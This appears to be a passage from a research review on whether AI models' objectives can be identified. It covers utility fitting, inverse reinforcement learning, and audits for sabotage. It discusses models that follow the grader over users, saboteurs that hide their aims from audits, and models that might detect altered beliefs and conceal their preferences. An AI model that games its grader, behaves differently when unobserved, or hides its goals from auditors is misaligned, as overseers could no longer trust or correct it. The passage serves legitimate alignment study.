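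The larger a model was, the better a utility function fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This is good evidence that these models rank outcomes. To test whether the ranking also guides what they do, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, although these answers were still only statements about what they would do.

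Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each comparison kept the task the same and varied whether the model ranked the outcome high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

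| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first | Model–task pairs with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for effort or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could do better work when asked, so the tasks left room for an effect. Over 8,400 comparisons, the 95% interval for the first row ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out a large average effect. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore consequences altogether, because attaching a harmful outcome to success made their work worse in another comparison. The fitted utilities predict a model's answers to questions about outcomes very well, but they seem to predict little about how hard the model will work to bring those outcomes about.

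Choices with real consequences may be more informative. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks that they then had to perform. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This method doesn't rely on what models say they would do, although a model's choice of a task may not predict how hard it works at it.

### Recovering the reward used in training

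Inverse reinforcement learning has a more definite target when it aims to recover the reward a developer used. Developers often train a model to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for departing from the original model. If training finds the exact optimum, the trained model's odds between two outputs equal the original model's odds multiplied by exp(ΔR/τ), where ΔR is the difference in reward. Suppose that, for some prompt, the original model writes a polite reply twice as often as a rude one, and the trained model writes the polite reply eight times as often as the rude one. The odds have quadrupled, so the polite reply has a reward 1.39τ higher. Someone who can compare the two models can therefore recover differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, up to the scale τ.

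In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover rewards from two small models that they had trained to avoid toxic text. Their inferred rewards classified toxic and non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. But the method produced a different reward after each of its 60 passes through the data, and many fitted about equally well. Among eight good rewards for the smaller model, some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because each reward could represent a different human preference. That seems too generous, since all 60 came from one run of an algorithm fitted to one model.

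In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards, whose width can show how much remains undetermined. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and they fix in advance how sensitive choices are to reward. They use pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from a model trained against toxicity and one from the original model. The distribution narrows as they add these pairs over five rounds, which they take as evidence that non-identifiability is falling.

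That inference is unsafe, as the earlier example of two parameters with an observable sum shows. Suppose each parameter starts with a variance of 1, and the researcher sees 99 readings of a₁ + a₂, each with an error variance of 1. Exact calculation gives a variance of about 0.50 for a₁, and no amount of further data can bring it below 0.5. But Bou and colleagues use an approximation that treats the parameters as independent, which here would give a variance of 0.01. With more data, the approximate distribution would keep shrinking towards a point, even though a whole line of parameter values would still fit the data. This example is inferred from how the approximation works, not taken from their paper, and it doesn't show how large the error was in their case.

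They also report that uncertainty about the reward rises with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. When the reward is a weighted sum, a text's uncertainty is a kind of squared distance from the average text, so a high correlation is almost automatic. This uncertainty helps to flag unusual inputs, but it can't flag an ordinary-looking input on which two objectives differ.

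In their most convincing test, they used the inferred reward to retrain the original model. The reward inferred after one round of data led to broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words but made little sense. Rewards inferred after two or more rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, so these later estimates were good enough for this purpose, whether or not they were unique.

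But the "true reward" in these experiments was the score from an automatic toxicity classifier. A model that avoids toxic text because readers dislike it would produce the same data as one that avoids whatever the classifier penalises, except where the classifier is wrong. Recovering the reward used in training therefore doesn't reveal which of these objectives the model ended up with.

### Objectives that training selects

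If objectives were random, two different ones would almost surely disagree on any reasonable test. Suppose each objective picks one of two outputs for each prompt, as if by tossing a coin. The chance that two such objectives agree on all 20 prompts in a test is about one in a million.

Training favours models that score well, and a model that helps users and one that follows the grader both score well wherever the grader is right. When developers find the grader rewarding the wrong thing, they correct it, which makes the two objectives agree on more of the prompts that developers examine. Random objectives would agree like this only by a one-in-a-million coincidence, but these objectives are not random, because developers were trying to make them agree. Similarly, experts who design a diagnostic test build in equalities that a generic theorem excludes.

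Højmark and colleagues make part of this argument. They note that a model which correctly anticipates the grader earns high reward, so training can't penalise it for this. Adding prompts on which user and grader disagree doesn't help if the same grader scores them, because the grader rewards the model that follows the grader. The link to measure zero is an inference and isn't in their paper.

Training may even favour following the grader. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking prevails, though it needs more variety if it is less likely at the start. This is only a toy model, though it fits the trend in o3. Varied environments helped to identify a robot's reward when the reward was fixed in advance, but varied training may change the objective that a researcher is trying to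 identify.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more similar as the models got larger, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. This similarity is evidence that objectives are not drawn uniformly, but a generic argument requires only that their distribution have a continuous density, however concentrated. Selection for agreement is a more serious problem because it pushes models towards exactly those objectives that tests fail to separate.

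If a test does include some disagreements, the weight w is identified at every value, but the disagreements may still be too rare to be useful. If the user and grader disagree on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such prompt. A service that handles a million similar prompts a day would get about 100 of them.

The share may also be higher in use than in tests. Graders are most likely to be wrong about work that is hard to check, and people may bring a model a lot of it. Many uses have no grader, and Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to what its developers intended. The volume of the set of objectives that a test fails to separate doesn't measure how often any of this happens. These numbers are illustrations, and none of these studies measures how common such disagreements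 are in tests or in use.

### Whether partial identification is enough

More optimistic researchers can reply that nobody needs to know a model's complete objective. Anthropic tested the narrower question of whether an audit can detect a model trained for sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent work together to audit five models. The pair identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's agents have also uncovered hidden goals in tests, and the company used these agents in its audits of Claude 4.

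These results show that an audit can rule out some bad objectives without identifying the true one. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide their aims, and *AuditBench* shows how much such training matters. An audit that catches every overt saboteur narrows the set to harmless models and saboteurs that hide their aims well.

Evidence from inside a model can further narrow the set of objectives it might have. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. In one, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In the other, researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's activity away from its internal representation of the grader, and the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Such an intervention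 helps separate objectives that produce the same outputs, because it should not affect a model that ignores its grader. This works only if the researchers have interpreted the internal activity correctly.

Behavioural tests can also be enough if the question is only how often a model misbehaves. A model that passes all of 10,000 independent tests probably fails in fewer than 3 cases in 10,000, whatever its objective. This holds only if the tests resemble actual use and the model behaves the same way in both. A model that follows its grader is the most likely to break the second condition, because it may behave differently when it believes nobody is grading.

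The method of contrasting beliefs addresses that weakness directly by testing how the model behaves when it believes something else about its grader. Højmark and colleagues worry that the method might stop working as models become more capable, because they could notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their true preferences. They also found that models recalled the documents less reliably in some environments, and suspect that complexity makes this worse. Their evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, but they expect failures to do the most harm in long projects such as automated AI research.
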